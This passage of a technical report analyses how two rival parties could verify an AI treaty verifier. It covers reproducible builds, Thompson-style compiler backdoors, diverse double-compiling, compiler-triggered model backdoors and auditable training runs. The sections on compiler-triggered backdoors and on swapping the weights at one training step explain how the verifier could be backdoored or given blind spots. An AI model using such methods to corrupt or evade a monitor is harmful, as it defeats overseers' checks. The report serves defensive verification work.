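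Experts from member states took part in the offline tests, according to a conference abstract by Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019). In July 2017, the data centre began to run NET-VISA in parallel with the older program. At first the analysts examined its results but did not use them in their final list. From January 2018 they used its seismic results systematically, and from June they used its results from all three types of wave data. They still reviewed the older program's list first, and then saw only the additional events from NET-VISA.

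Ali, Qorbani and colleagues later measured the effect in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, comparing the first 1,200 days of regular use with two earlier periods of the same length. The analysts' list had grown by 4.6%, or about seven events a day, and the number of events that analysts added after checking the programs' suggestions had grown by 17.9%. Earthquake activity and the station network also changed, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the older program's own list shrank slightly over the same years, so a general rise in earthquakes is an unlikely explanation. Ali and colleagues recommended making NET-VISA the main program.

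Replacing the older program with NET-VISA took longer than NET-VISA's developers had hoped. In 2019, they listed full replacement among their next steps, "if sufficient confidence is established". In 2021, Saragiotis and colleagues expected it soon. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) described tests of the latest version in a full copy of the operational system, with an analyst reviewing the results. That year's tender still included fixing problems found in testing and reducing the number of false events.

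In September 2025, *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues) presented long-term priors, which the program learns from roughly five to ten years of data and then uses unchanged for a year or more. Keeping the priors unchanged should make the program's results more consistent over time, and gives reviewers a fixed version to examine. Around the same time, Working Group B's experts on wave data reviewed six presentations on the replacement and recommended it. The working group agreed that NET-VISA, with long-term priors, should produce the list from which analysts start. CTBTO's annual report, published in June 2026, records this approval but gives no date for the switch.

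### How much of this carries over

A and B could copy the order of the steps. CTBTO tested the new program on stored data, ran it in parallel with the old one, and then used it to suggest events that the old one had missed. It approved the new program as the main one only after more than seven years of that last stage. The middle stage closely matches the proposal to run U2 beside the old verifier while A and B argue about it, and it shows that states will accept such an arrangement for a machine-learning program. Some of the delay came from adding features rather than from distrust, and nobody had a pressing reason to hurry because the treaty was not yet in force. Even so, if adopting a new model took 16 years, the verifier would always be badly out of date.

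The evidence is much weaker on cheating, because NET-VISA learns almost entirely from earthquakes, which do not adapt to the program that detects them. A state planning a secret test could, for example, wait for a large earthquake and hide the explosion among its aftershocks. Le Bras and colleagues planned to test NET-VISA on simulated explosions of this kind in 2019, along with explosions where the network is least sensitive. A and B would face this problem with every new type of training run, since the engineers who design the runs may know what the verifier looks for.

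CTBTO's members also have much less reason to fear a sabotaged update, because they receive the raw data. CTBTO distributes analysis software, "NDC in a box", that lets national experts examine the data themselves. If NET-VISA missed explosions in one country, a rival with its own seismologists might still find them. A and B will not show each other their raw logs, so they lack this safeguard.

As a further protection, analysts review the events that NET-VISA proposes, decide which to keep and correct the details. In 2020 they changed the timing of more than 300,000 wave arrivals that the software had picked, 73% of the total. The parties governing the AI verifier could only partly reproduce this protection, because the verifier will have to read far more logs than people can check.

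Review by people is also limited because NET-VISA learns from the analysts' lists, and since 2018 the analysts have partly relied on NET-VISA to suggest events. If both consistently miss some kind of event, it will be missing from the next round of training data too, and the program will learn to treat it as improbable. Keeping the older program running as a second source of suggestions would reduce this risk. A and B could likewise keep an old verifier running after they replace it.

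Finally, experts can read much of what NET-VISA has learned. Its prior for locations is a map of where events usually occur, so a Russian seismologist could see whether somebody had lowered the probability of events in Nevada. U2's 40 million added weights have no such map, and A and B could not find a blind spot in them by inspecting them.

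## Reproducible builds and trust in compilers, frameworks and dependencies

Reading U1's source code is not enough for A and B to know what the verifier's computer is running. Russian experts have the same problem with CTBTO's open-source programs. The computer runs a file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code. Few people can read such a file, and whoever compiled it could have added something that isn't in the source code.

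A and B can detect most changes introduced during compilation by each compiling the code themselves and comparing hashes of the resulting files. This requires a reproducible build, which independent builders can repeat to obtain an identical program file. If the hashes match, neither party has altered the file during compilation, unless both compilers made the same hidden change.

### How A and B would build the same file

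1. **Fix the inputs.** A and B agree on the exact source code, compiler, libraries and build commands, and list a hash for each.
2. **Isolate the build.** The build must not use anything outside the list. Grove and Vick (2026), in *StageX*, show build recipes that switch off the network before compiling, so that a build cannot download an unlisted file.
3. **Remove what varies.** Build tools often write the current time into their output. Cascadian (2026), in *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software*, describes a setting that gives compilers an agreed date instead. A and B also sort lists of files, because two computers may read the same folder in a different order.
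4. **Build separately.** The two computers will still differ. Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists differences to expect between builders, including the clock, the processor, the amount of memory and the order of files on disk. None of these should affect the result.
5. **Compare the hashes.** Each party commits to its hash before seeing the other's, so neither can skip the work and copy the answer.

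Debian, a free operating system with about 37,000 source packages, shows that a large project can make most of its software reproducible. Volunteers rebuild its packages and compare them with the files that Debian distributes. In May 2026, 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in Debian's next version matched exactly, and 512 source packages did not (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). The most common causes of mismatches are timestamps and the names of the folders where builders work. In the same month, Debian began to block new packages that nobody can reproduce and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible, although the release team can grant exceptions (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*).

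A and B could not tolerate even a few exceptions, because a saboteur needs only one unreproducible package. On one computer that Levsen used as an example, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible.

The figures are much worse for Python, the language of most machine-learning software. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) used two automatic tools to rebuild popular Python packages. Only 15.4% of the releases built by one tool and 19.1% of those built by the other were identical to the published files. Many differences were harmless, such as a record of the packaging tool's version. After the researchers removed such details, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from matching source code were equivalent to the published packages.

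This looser comparison suits a company checking thousands of packages, but is riskier between rivals. Someone could use the rules for ignoring differences to hide something, so A and B would have to examine those rules too. They would be safer using fewer packages and repairing each build until the files match exactly.

A and B also need to keep copies of every input, because a public website may no longer have the right library if they want to recheck an old verdict in five years. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had been reproducible when published. They could build 83%, and 94% of those were still identical to the originals. Missing dependencies caused most of the build failures.

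### Signatures from several builders

Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running the Bitcoin network, has many users who don't trust each other and could lose money to a corrupted release. Several contributors build each release on their own computers and publish signed lists of the resulting files' hashes. Anyone can compare the lists, and if an attacker used one contributor's computer to alter a build, its hash would not match the others.

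StageX, a set of software packages for building other programs, requires several independent parties to reproduce and sign each release before it is published, so that no single person or computer can compromise it (Vick and Grove, 2026).

A and B could use the same method with only two builders, although a third, perhaps the secretariat, would help when they disagree. The builders' independence matters more than the number of signatures, because five signatures from A's ministries would give B no more assurance than one.

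### The release file that did not match the repository

Builders can all produce identical copies of a program that contains a backdoor if they start from the wrong source code. This could have happened with XZ Utils, a compression program that most versions of Linux include. In early 2024 a maintainer using the name Jia Tan, who had spent about two years gaining trust within the project, published two releases with a backdoor.

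The release files contained a build script that was not in the public repository, where other developers could have read it. During compilation, the script extracted hidden code from what looked like test data and added it to a library. On some systems the program for remote logins loads this library, so the attacker could have run commands on those computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor that March while investigating logins that took half a second too long.

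Builders who all used the release file would have obtained matching hashes and the same backdoor. If they had used the repository, the hidden code would have stayed inactive because the repository lacked the script that activated it. A and B should therefore build only from the repository and identify the reviewed version by its hash, because a maintainer can move a label such as "version 1.5.2" to different code.

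Finding the right version of the source code afterwards can be difficult. Li, Jiang and colleagues tried to match 2,984 Python packages to the code in their repositories, and version labels failed to identify the right code for 15% of them. Dietrich and White describe a case in which a tool chose code from just before the version number changed, so it successfully built version 1.5.1 of a package when the researchers had asked for 1.5.2.

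### Thompson's compiler

Even with the right source code, A and B have to trust the compiler. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler can contain a backdoor that appears in no source code at all. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used Unix's own compiler:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that it recognised the Unix login program and compiled it to accept a secret password as well as the correct one.
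2. He added another change that recognised the source code of the compiler itself and inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He removed both changes from the source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login program finds nothing wrong. But when they compile the compiler's clean source with the installed compiler, the new compiler again contains both changes.

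Thompson tried his compiler backdoor on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler (2010) writes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that nobody detected it. Personal notes titled *Trusting Trust* report instead that a programmer noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. If the notes are right, a small mistake by Thompson exposed the backdoor, and a more careful attacker might have avoided that mistake.

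If A and B both compile U1 with the same corrupted compiler, they will get the same corrupted parser and the same hash, so comparing the hashes will not reveal the corruption.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's remedy is to check the suspect compiler with a different compiler. Henry Spencer posted the basic idea in 1998, and Wheeler worked out the details and gave the first public demonstration. Let C be the suspect compiler's program file, s its published source code, T a second compiler, and c(s, X) the file that compiler X produces from s.

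1. Check that C can reproduce itself: c(s, C) = C.
2. Compile the source with the second compiler: D = c(s, T).
3. Compile the same source again with the result: E = c(s, D).
4. Compare E with C, bit for bit.

D will usually look very different from C, because T generates different machine instructions. But if s really is the source of C, D and C should do the same thing when they run, so they should produce the same output from the same source code. C produces C when it compiles s, so D should too, and E should equal C.

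Steps 2 and 3 never run C, so a Thompson-style backdoor in C cannot copy itself into E. If C has one, C and E will differ.

The method assumes that both compilers interpret the language the same way, at least for the features that s uses. Compilation must also always give the same output from the same inputs, and T must not contain the same hidden change as C. T can be slow or have other faults, as long as they do not affect the result.

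If both compilers contain the same hidden change, T inserts it into D, D inserts it into E, and E matches the corrupted C, so the test passes and the backdoor remains. If T contains a different change that affects s, E and C will almost certainly differ. A and B will then know that something is wrong, but not which compiler is at fault.

A and B don't have to agree on T, so the method suits rivals. If A has corrupted C, B can test it with a compiler that B trusts, and A avoids detection only if it has also put the same change into B's compiler. Wheeler suggests making this harder by using an old compiler from its original disks, since its makers are unlikely to have designed it to corrupt a compiler that didn't exist yet. B could also run the test on a different type of computer.

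A match shows only that C corresponds to its source. If the source contains a backdoor, so does C, and people still have to read the source to find it. Wheeler also warns that an attacker could add malicious code to version 2 of the compiler and remove it from version 3. If the defenders skip the test on version 2 and use it to compile version 3, the backdoor can survive even though version 3's source is clean. A and B should therefore repeat the test for every new compiler in the baseline.

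### Building everything from 181 bytes

The alternative to checking an existing compiler is to build a new one from almost nothing. A Linux system traditionally begins with ready-made program files that its developers take on trust. The GNU Guix project reports that its own files came to about 250 megabytes, far too much for anyone to inspect.

The bootstrapping project behind GNU Mes, a small compiler system, starts instead from a program called hex0, which converts pairs of typed hexadecimal digits into bytes. A programmer can use it to enter a slightly better tool by hand, then use that tool to make another. After several steps, the chain reaches a simple C compiler, then Mes, then an old version of GCC, and finally a modern GCC. The starting program for ordinary PC processors is 181 bytes long (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025, *GNU Mes' Full Source Bootstrap fixes "Trusting Trust"*), so an expert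 from each side could check every byte in an afternoon.

They would also have to read the source code for all the later steps, which is much longer but easier to read than machine code. Bitcoin Core has used this work for more than five years, and StageX starts from the same 181 bytes.

The work is advanced but unfinished. Nieuwenhuizen, who wrote Mes, said in October 2025 that the chain still used very old software and that he could not yet claim a complete solution. According to GNU Mes, a driver program of about 25 megabytes from outside the chain helps run the steps. The Linux kernel must also already be running, although other projects are developing much smaller replacements. GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) show that in June a developer got one of the C compiler steps to work directly on 64-bit PC and ARM processors, with patches that the main project had not yet adopted.

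Newer languages add further steps. Building version 1.95 of the Rust compiler normally requires version 1.94, which requires 1.93, and so on. Cascadian reported in April 2026 that a separate compiler written in C++ could build version 1.90 directly, which removes most of the chain.

### Closed drivers and thousands of packages

These methods work best for U1, because a parser can be a small program in a common language. They are much harder to apply to the software that runs the model. NVIDIA publishes the source code for part of its Linux driver, but not for the firmware or for important libraries that do a model's arithmetic. A and B cannot rebuild the unpublished software or apply diverse double-compiling to it, so they can only confirm its hash.

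Open packages can also be hard to rebuild. Dietrich and White excluded 1,731 of the 12,180 Python releases in their sample because they contained compiled parts, which neither tool could rebuild. Machine-learning frameworks typically have such parts, so the low figures for Python probably understate the difficulty. Attackers have already hijacked the automatic build process of ultralytics, a computer-vision package, and inserted a program that mined cryptocurrency. Comparing the package with an independent build could have exposed the change.

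A and B could reduce the problem by using less software for the verifier than researchers use for training. The verifier only has to run a fixed model on a fixed type of chip, so it needs no tools for drawing graphs or trying out new designs. A small C program could replace much of the Python software.

For closed libraries, they could check the results instead of the code. Hawkeye, the method for replaying a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, could be part of such a check. Suppose a corrupted library hides violations in 12 of A's logs, and B replays a random 1% of all logs with independently written software. B's chance of picking at least one of the 12 is

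1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%.

At 10% of logs, the chance rises to about 72%. B would need to replay the whole calculation, not just the multiplications, which would be slow but would not require NVIDIA's source code.

### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Engineers often use a model compiler to turn a general description of a model into fast code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (2022) showed that a malicious model compiler can insert a backdoor into the compiled program without changing the weights. The backdoor worked every time its trigger appeared in the input and had no effect on other inputs. A later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), calls this kind of attack the modern analogue of Thompson's.

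A and B cannot find such a backdoor by examining the original model, because that model does not contain it. They would have to check the model compiler, which they can do with the methods above if its source code is open.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that works even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. Compilation slightly changes the rounding in a model's calculations. The researchers prepared models in which these differences activated a backdoor, so that each model behaved normally before compilation and responded to a trigger in its input afterwards. They tested six models, three compilers and two hardware configurations, and the trigger always worked in the compiled versions. They also found natural triggers, which nobody had planted, in 31 of 100 real-world models.

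Reproducible builds would not reveal this attack. A and B could compile the prepared model separately with uncompromised compilers, get identical hashes, and both install the backdoor. They therefore need to test the compiled model on the hardware that will run it, since tests run before compilation may miss the backdoor. They should also treat a new model compiler as a major change, even when the weights stay the same.

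These experiments used various deep-learning models, not a treaty verifier, and an attacker would need to influence the model or its compiler. A party that helps build the verifier might well have that influence.

### Hardware that neither side can fully check

A clean program can still give wrong results on a corrupted chip. Thompson noted that his argument also applied to microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, where a well-installed fault would be almost impossible to find. Wheeler thought his method could cover microcode. But checking a physical chip would require a way to show that two chips are equal, and nobody has one for advanced processors.

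If A and B cannot agree on a chip, each can run its own copy of the verifier on hardware it trusts, much as each side runs its own checker in Cankaya's scheme. Both machines read the same logs, and people review any log that either machine flags. A corrupted chip in A's machine cannot hide A's violations from B's machine. The chip could still cause false alarms against B, but B could ask for a replay on other hardware. Running two copies costs about twice as much as running one, and B's machine would need a sealed room inside A's data centre, as in Cankaya's scheme.

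Old hardware could help for the same reason that an old compiler does. A chip made before anyone designed the verifier is unlikely to contain a circuit that recognises it. But the chip might have a more general weakness that its maker could exploit later, and older chips are slower.

Nuclear researchers have tried to make verification hardware simple enough for both sides to understand. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, describes a 2016 prototype for confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead of a known type without revealing its design. The prototype compares the object's gamma rays with those of a reference object and displays only whether they match. The team built it for about $700 from a small general-purpose computer board, a radiation detector interface and open software.

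Kütt and colleagues tested the device on ordinary radioactive sources. It reliably distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium nearby, in 50 one-minute measurements of each. However, the board's maker had not published the whole hardware design, so the researchers regarded the board as a temporary choice. They suggested that a later version might avoid a complex processor.

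This approach cannot run the verifier. The board has 512 megabytes of memory, and the verifier's weights alone need about 32 times that. But a simple computer could do some of the most sensitive work around the model. It could hash the weights as they load, check both parties' signatures, and let only a log number and a yes or no leave the sealed room. A and B could both examine this small device closely, even if they never fully trusted the GPUs behind it.

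### U1 with two different hashes

Suppose A and B each build U1 from the same reviewed source code. A's program file has a hash beginning 3f9c, and B's has one beginning b71e. The different hashes show that the files differ, but the difference could be a folder name or a backdoor.

They first rebuild on the same computers. A gets 3f9c again and B gets b71e again, so the difference is stable and random ordering is an unlikely cause. They then check the hashes of all the listed inputs, which match.

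Next they exchange the program files and compare them with diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two files and shows where they differ. The only differences it finds are the name of the folder each side used and a table of dates on which clocks change. The table matters because U1 is meant to handle those dates correctly.

The engineers trace the table to the build script, which copied it from each computer's operating system. Nobody had listed it as an input, and A's copy was a year out of date. Neither side had cheated, but A's version of the parser would have looked for the repeated hour on the wrong night. A and B add the current table to the list of inputs, agree on a folder name and build again. Both builds now produce 58d2, so A and B can sign.

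Real mismatches can be harder to explain. When Wheeler first tested his method on a small C compiler, the files did not match, and he had to work hard to find out why. A fault in the compiler had produced longer instructions with the same effect. The compiler also stored a ten-byte number in a twelve-byte space without clearing the last two bytes, which kept whatever data was already there. After he corrected both problems, the files were identical.

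If A and B cannot find the cause, they can exchange complete copies of their build software. If A's computer produces b71e when it uses B's copy, the difference lies in the software, and they can test the compilers with diverse double-compiling. If A's computer still produces 3f9c, they should suspect the hardware or the part of the operating system they did not exchange.

A could also create a mismatch on purpose to delay U1. It only has to change one byte and report the resulting hash. A and B should therefore require each builder to hand over its program file, inputs and build record. If neither B nor the secretariat can reproduce A's file from the inputs A supplied, the mismatch should not count as evidence against U1. If A still refuses to sign, the arrangement for pending repairs applies, as after any other unsupported objection.

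## Reproducible training runs: proving how the new weights were made

A and B can check U1 by reading and rebuilding the code, but U3 would give them 8 billion new weights that nobody can read. Those weights come from a training run, so the parties have to check the run. They want to prove that the weights resulted from the specified data, code, starting point and random seed, and from nothing else.

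A training run is a long chain of steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a new batch of examples d:

(wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(wₜ, sₜ, dₜ).

Here w stands for the weights, f for the training code with its settings, and s for the optimiser state, a set of running averages that the code uses to set the size of each adjustment. The random seed is the number the code uses to generate every apparently random choice, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If f always gives exactly the same output for the same input, B can repeat A's run and compare a single hash at the end.

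The hard part is proving that nothing else went into the new weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, 2023) point out that a dishonest trainer could declare the finished weights to be the starting point and invent a run that never happened. The trainer could also alter or reorder examples so that each step moves the weights in a chosen direction. To prevent this, they propose that the trainer commit to the seed and the order of the data in advance. A and B could each supply half of the seed, committing to it before seeing the other half.

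### Repeating a run on different hardware

Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting identical bits on different types of machine.

Rounding differences between chips build up during training because each step starts from the result of the last. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two NVIDIA GPUs and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models on three types of GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and the models still diverged. If B repeated A's run under these conditions, the hashes would differ even if both sides were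 honest, so A could tamper with the run and blame rounding for the mismatch.

B could avoid most of this by using the same type of chip as A. But a fault or a planted circuit in that chip might then corrupt both runs in the same way. If B can repeat the run on another manufacturer's chip, B checks A's hardware as well as A's honesty.

### How Open-1B made every step repeatable

The company Gensyn trained Open-1B, which it describes as the first fully auditable open-source language model. The model has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100 GPUs in six computers.

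Donaghy and colleagues began with the arithmetic on each chip. Gensyn's library of operations, RepOps, adds the terms of every sum in the same order on all hardware. It also removes smaller differences between chips. Some chips round once when computing a × b + c and others round twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes all other chips do the same.

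An ordinary random number generator keeps a running state, so the number a particular weight receives can depend on how the chip divides its work. Open-1B's software instead computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Each number is therefore the same on every machine, regardless of the order in which the machine computes them.

The data also has to arrive in the same order whatever the size of the cluster. Donaghy and colleagues define a single sequence of text windows that depends only on the seed and the lists of files. With R GPUs, the software assigns window m to GPU number m mod R, the remainder after dividing m by R. Window 30 goes to GPU 30 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 6 in a cluster of 8, but it contains the same text and belongs to the same step in both.

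Finally, the GPUs have to combine their results. Each one uses its share of the text to calculate a gradient, which is a list of proposed adjustments to the weights. The cluster adds the eight gradients within each computer in numerical order and then combines the six computers' totals in a fixed pattern of pairs.

An auditor with one device can therefore imitate the whole cluster:

1. Load the recorded state from just before the step.
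2. Process GPU 0's share of the text, then GPU 1's, and so on up to GPU 47. In the main part of the run, this means 288 small batches in a row.
3. Add the gradients in the same order as the cluster did.
4. Adjust the weights once and compare the hash with the published one.

A typical step in the main part of the run took the cluster 28 seconds. One H100 would need about 22 minutes for the same step if it ran at the cluster's speed per GPU. The audit software also runs on ordinary processors and Apple computers.

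Gensyn published a hash covering the data, weights, optimiser state and gradients for every step, but it saved a full checkpoint only every 100 steps. To check step 5,060, an auditor has to either replay the run from step 5,000 or get the state just before step 5,060 from someone else and compare its hash with the published one.

### What this costs

The run took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of training. On all six computers, the reproducible software was 5.2 times slower than an optimised version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework. On one computer it was 6.8 times slower.

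These ratios leave out the hashing, which added about six seconds to each step. With hashing, the cluster processed about 169,000 tokens a second, compared with 1,136,000 for PyTorch without it, so the full slowdown was closer to 6.7 times. At PyTorch's speed, the same 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of the delay from hashing by doing it on the GPUs.

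Open-1B also scores lower than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, averaging 25.4 against 31.9 on the same tests. OLMo 2 learned from ten times as much text, so we can't tell from this comparison whether reproducible arithmetic makes a model worse. But Gensyn used less text partly because the reproducible software was slow. For the same reason, it did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit integers, since reproducible 16-bit arithmetic would have been about 1.6 times slower still. By the end of training, Open-1B's error on its training text differed by about 0.2 nats from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version, so using integers probably made the model somewhat less capable.

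The verifier has about five times as many weights as Open-1B. If computation grows in proportion to weights and text, training a model of that size on OLMo 2's 4 trillion tokens would take about 50 times as much, or ten weeks on 960 H100s. Two governments could afford this occasionally, though not for every update. The estimate assumes that the software works as efficiently on a much larger cluster, but Gensyn has measured it on no more than six computers. A and B would also need the source code of RepOps, which Gensyn calls proprietary, and a version of it for any Huawei chips they wanted to use.

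### Narrowing a dispute to one calculation

Suppose A and B each train the new weights from the same agreed inputs and get different hashes. One of them has made a mistake or cheated, and they want to find out which without a third full run.

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues adapted a method from blockchains to audit training runs. The trainer and an auditor each store hashes of their weights at regular intervals, then repeatedly halve the range of steps to find where their runs diverged. In a run as long as Open-1B's, 17 comparisons would be enough to find the exact step. To keep honest runs identical, the trainer calculated in 64-bit arithmetic, rounded to 32 bits and recorded which way it had rounded the close cases, so that the auditor could round them the same way. This produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for models of up to 117 million weights.

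Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, object that the method assumes rounding errors always stay within the extra bits, which nobody can guarantee. They used an earlier version of RepOps instead, so the trainers do not have to record their rounding. Their procedure also continues the search inside the step:

1. Suppose the run has 8,000 steps. Each side sends 20 hashes, one for every 400 steps, to a referee, who finds the first interval in which they disagree.
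2. Both sides replay those 400 steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps. Another round narrows it to one. By then, each side has repeated about 5% of the run.
3. Both sides send a hash for every operation in that step, such as a single matrix multiplication.
4. The referee recalculates the first operation on which they disagree, if the hashes alone don't settle the matter.

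The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model, so a small secretariat could fill the role. Storage is also manageable, since 20 checkpoints of 32-bit weights for a model the size of the verifier take up a few hundred gigabytes.

The result is correct as long as at least one trainer is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes match and no dispute arises. This is a serious weakness for a customer who hires two companies, since the companies might collude. It matters less for A and B, because neither has an obvious reason to help the other build a blind spot into the verifier.

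In Arun and colleagues' tests, RepOps added 67% to the time for training a model with 1 billion weights on an A100, and 126% to the time for training an adapter on a model with 8 billion. These slowdowns look much smaller than Open-1B's fivefold slowdown, probably because Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary 32-bit training. Most developers now train with faster, less precise arithmetic, as in the PyTorch version that Donaghy and colleagues used for comparison. Arun and colleagues also used only one GPU at a time.

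Hawkeye could settle some disputes without slowing the training, because it copies the original GPU's rounding. An A100, for example, adds 16 products in two groups of eight, while an H100 adds all 16 at once with one more bit of precision. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, Hawkeye takes between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. This is fast enough for one disputed multiplication, but by a rough calculation, a single training step of Open-1B contains as much work as 200,000 of these multiplications, which would take the same processor about four months.

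Badash and colleagues have not yet built Hawkeye into a complete model, and it does not cover attention. A and B would also have to train on the same type of GPU, since otherwise their results would differ even if both ran the training honestly.

### How many steps B has to check

If only A trains the model, B has to decide how much of the run to replay. Suppose A altered k of the T steps, and B picks m steps at random after A has published all the hashes. Each pick misses the altered steps with probability 1 − k/T, so B's chance of finding at least one is about

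1 − (1 − k/T)ᵐ.

For a run of 80,957 steps, this gives:

| Steps altered | 100 checked | 1,000 checked | 10,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 12% | 71% |
| 100 | 12% | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 71% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Spot checks work well against a trainer who cheats often. If A had secretly added examples to 1% of the steps, replaying 300 randomly chosen steps would expose the cheating with 95% probability.

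They are nearly useless against a single altered step, and one step can be enough to compromise the verifier. Late in the run, A could replace the correct weights with a version it had trained elsewhere to ignore certain violations, and then continue normally. Every other step would replay perfectly, because each begins from the state the previous step recorded. B could first check the steps with the largest changes to the weights, but A could keep its change small. If B never checks the same step twice, its chance of finding the altered one is m/T, so it would have to replay 76,910 steps to reach 95%.

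*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) greatly reduces the overhead of spot checks. Its software records a compact sketch of the weights at every step and replays random steps during the run. In a test with 2.02 billion weights, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. But the chance of catching a cheat still depends on how many steps the trainer altered. The faster version also relies on a protected program inside the trainer's own computer and assumes that the trainer cannot imitate or modify that program. Liu and Sharma designed the system mainly to make published research more trustworthy, and a state that controls the whole data centre would be a much stronger opponent.

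Choi and colleagues' test avoids replaying most of the run. A model usually does a little better on examples it has just seen, so they compare its error on an example d with its average error on examples kept out of training:

memorisation of d = average error on unused examples − error on d.

This value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d, and it did in experiments with GPT-2 and with models of up to 1 billion weights. The checks used as little as 1.3% of the compute of the original training.

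The test is good evidence that A used the data it declared, but weak evidence that A used no other data. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to only a few examples. Donaghy and colleagues consider this a serious gap because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Why A and B cannot each check half

Ruling out even one altered step requires checking every step. One H100 would need more than three and a half years to replay all of Open-1B's training. Gensyn therefore proposes that many independent auditors each certify some of the steps. The auditors can work at the same time because the checkpoints divide the run into 810 segments that anyone can replay separately. With 480 GPUs, the whole audit would take about three days.

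A and B can't each check only half the segments, because each would have to trust the other's checks, and parties with that much trust would hardly need an audit. If A altered step 70,000 and that step is in A's half, A will certify it as correct. B will find that its own half matches and miss the alteration.

B therefore has to replay everything that A trained, or leave some of it to auditors it has its own reasons to trust. Alternatively, both parties could train the model in full and use Verde's procedure if their hashes differ. At Open-1B's speed with hashing, the two runs together would take about 13 times as much computing time as one ordinary run.

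### Auditing secret training data

B can replay a run only if its computers can read the data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, expects developers to refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings. A and B already share the verifier's weights, but the best examples for U2 might be logs from A's own data centres, which A wants to keep secret.

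B could place its own computer in a sealed room inside A's data centre, replay the run there and let only the hashes out. This would confirm that A trained on the files it had committed to, without showing B what was in them.

Cryptography might do the same without a sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. According to Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), existing proofs of training establish that a model came from a committed dataset and a random seed, with the correct algorithm applied at every iteration. The work of proving therefore grows with the length of the run. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

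Adapters are the most promising case. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single steps of adapter training on models of up to 13 billion weights while hiding both the weights and the data. For one training example on the slowest model, the proof took 249 seconds and the cryptographic commitments took 554 seconds, while checking the proof took less than four seconds. Suppose U2 needs 50,000 examples and each takes seven minutes. If the total time grew in proportion, one GPU would need about eight months and 48 GPUs about five days. That would be feasible for A and B, but the paper measured only steps with one example each, not a complete run.

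Proving a full retraining run is much further from being practical. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) regard a proof of every training step as impractical for large language models, and instead prove how well the finished model performs. A commits to the weights, B then chooses the test examples, and A proves the score without revealing the weights. The parts of the calculation they measured took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. This could help if a company refused to show A and B a base model's weights, but it proves nothing about how the company trained the model.

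Other methods verify narrower claims. Liu and Sharma's records let an auditor check whether a run included or excluded a particular example, though confirming an exclusion requires access to the training data. *ZKPROV* (2025) offers a statistical guarantee that a model could not have reached its state without the claimed dataset, but it does not rule out additional data, which B would worry about most.

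The largest models in these experiments were:

| Method | Largest model | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights | Identical training on three types of GPU |
| Verde (Arun and colleagues) | 8 billion | Speed of reproducible adapter training; 1 billion for training all weights |
| Hawkeye (Badash and colleagues) | No complete model | Single matrix multiplications |
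| Open-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion | A complete reproducible training run |
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion | Signs that a model trained on the declared data |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Sketches of every step and random replays |
| zkLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion | Proof of one adapter step with one example |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | Parts of a proof of the finished model's performance |

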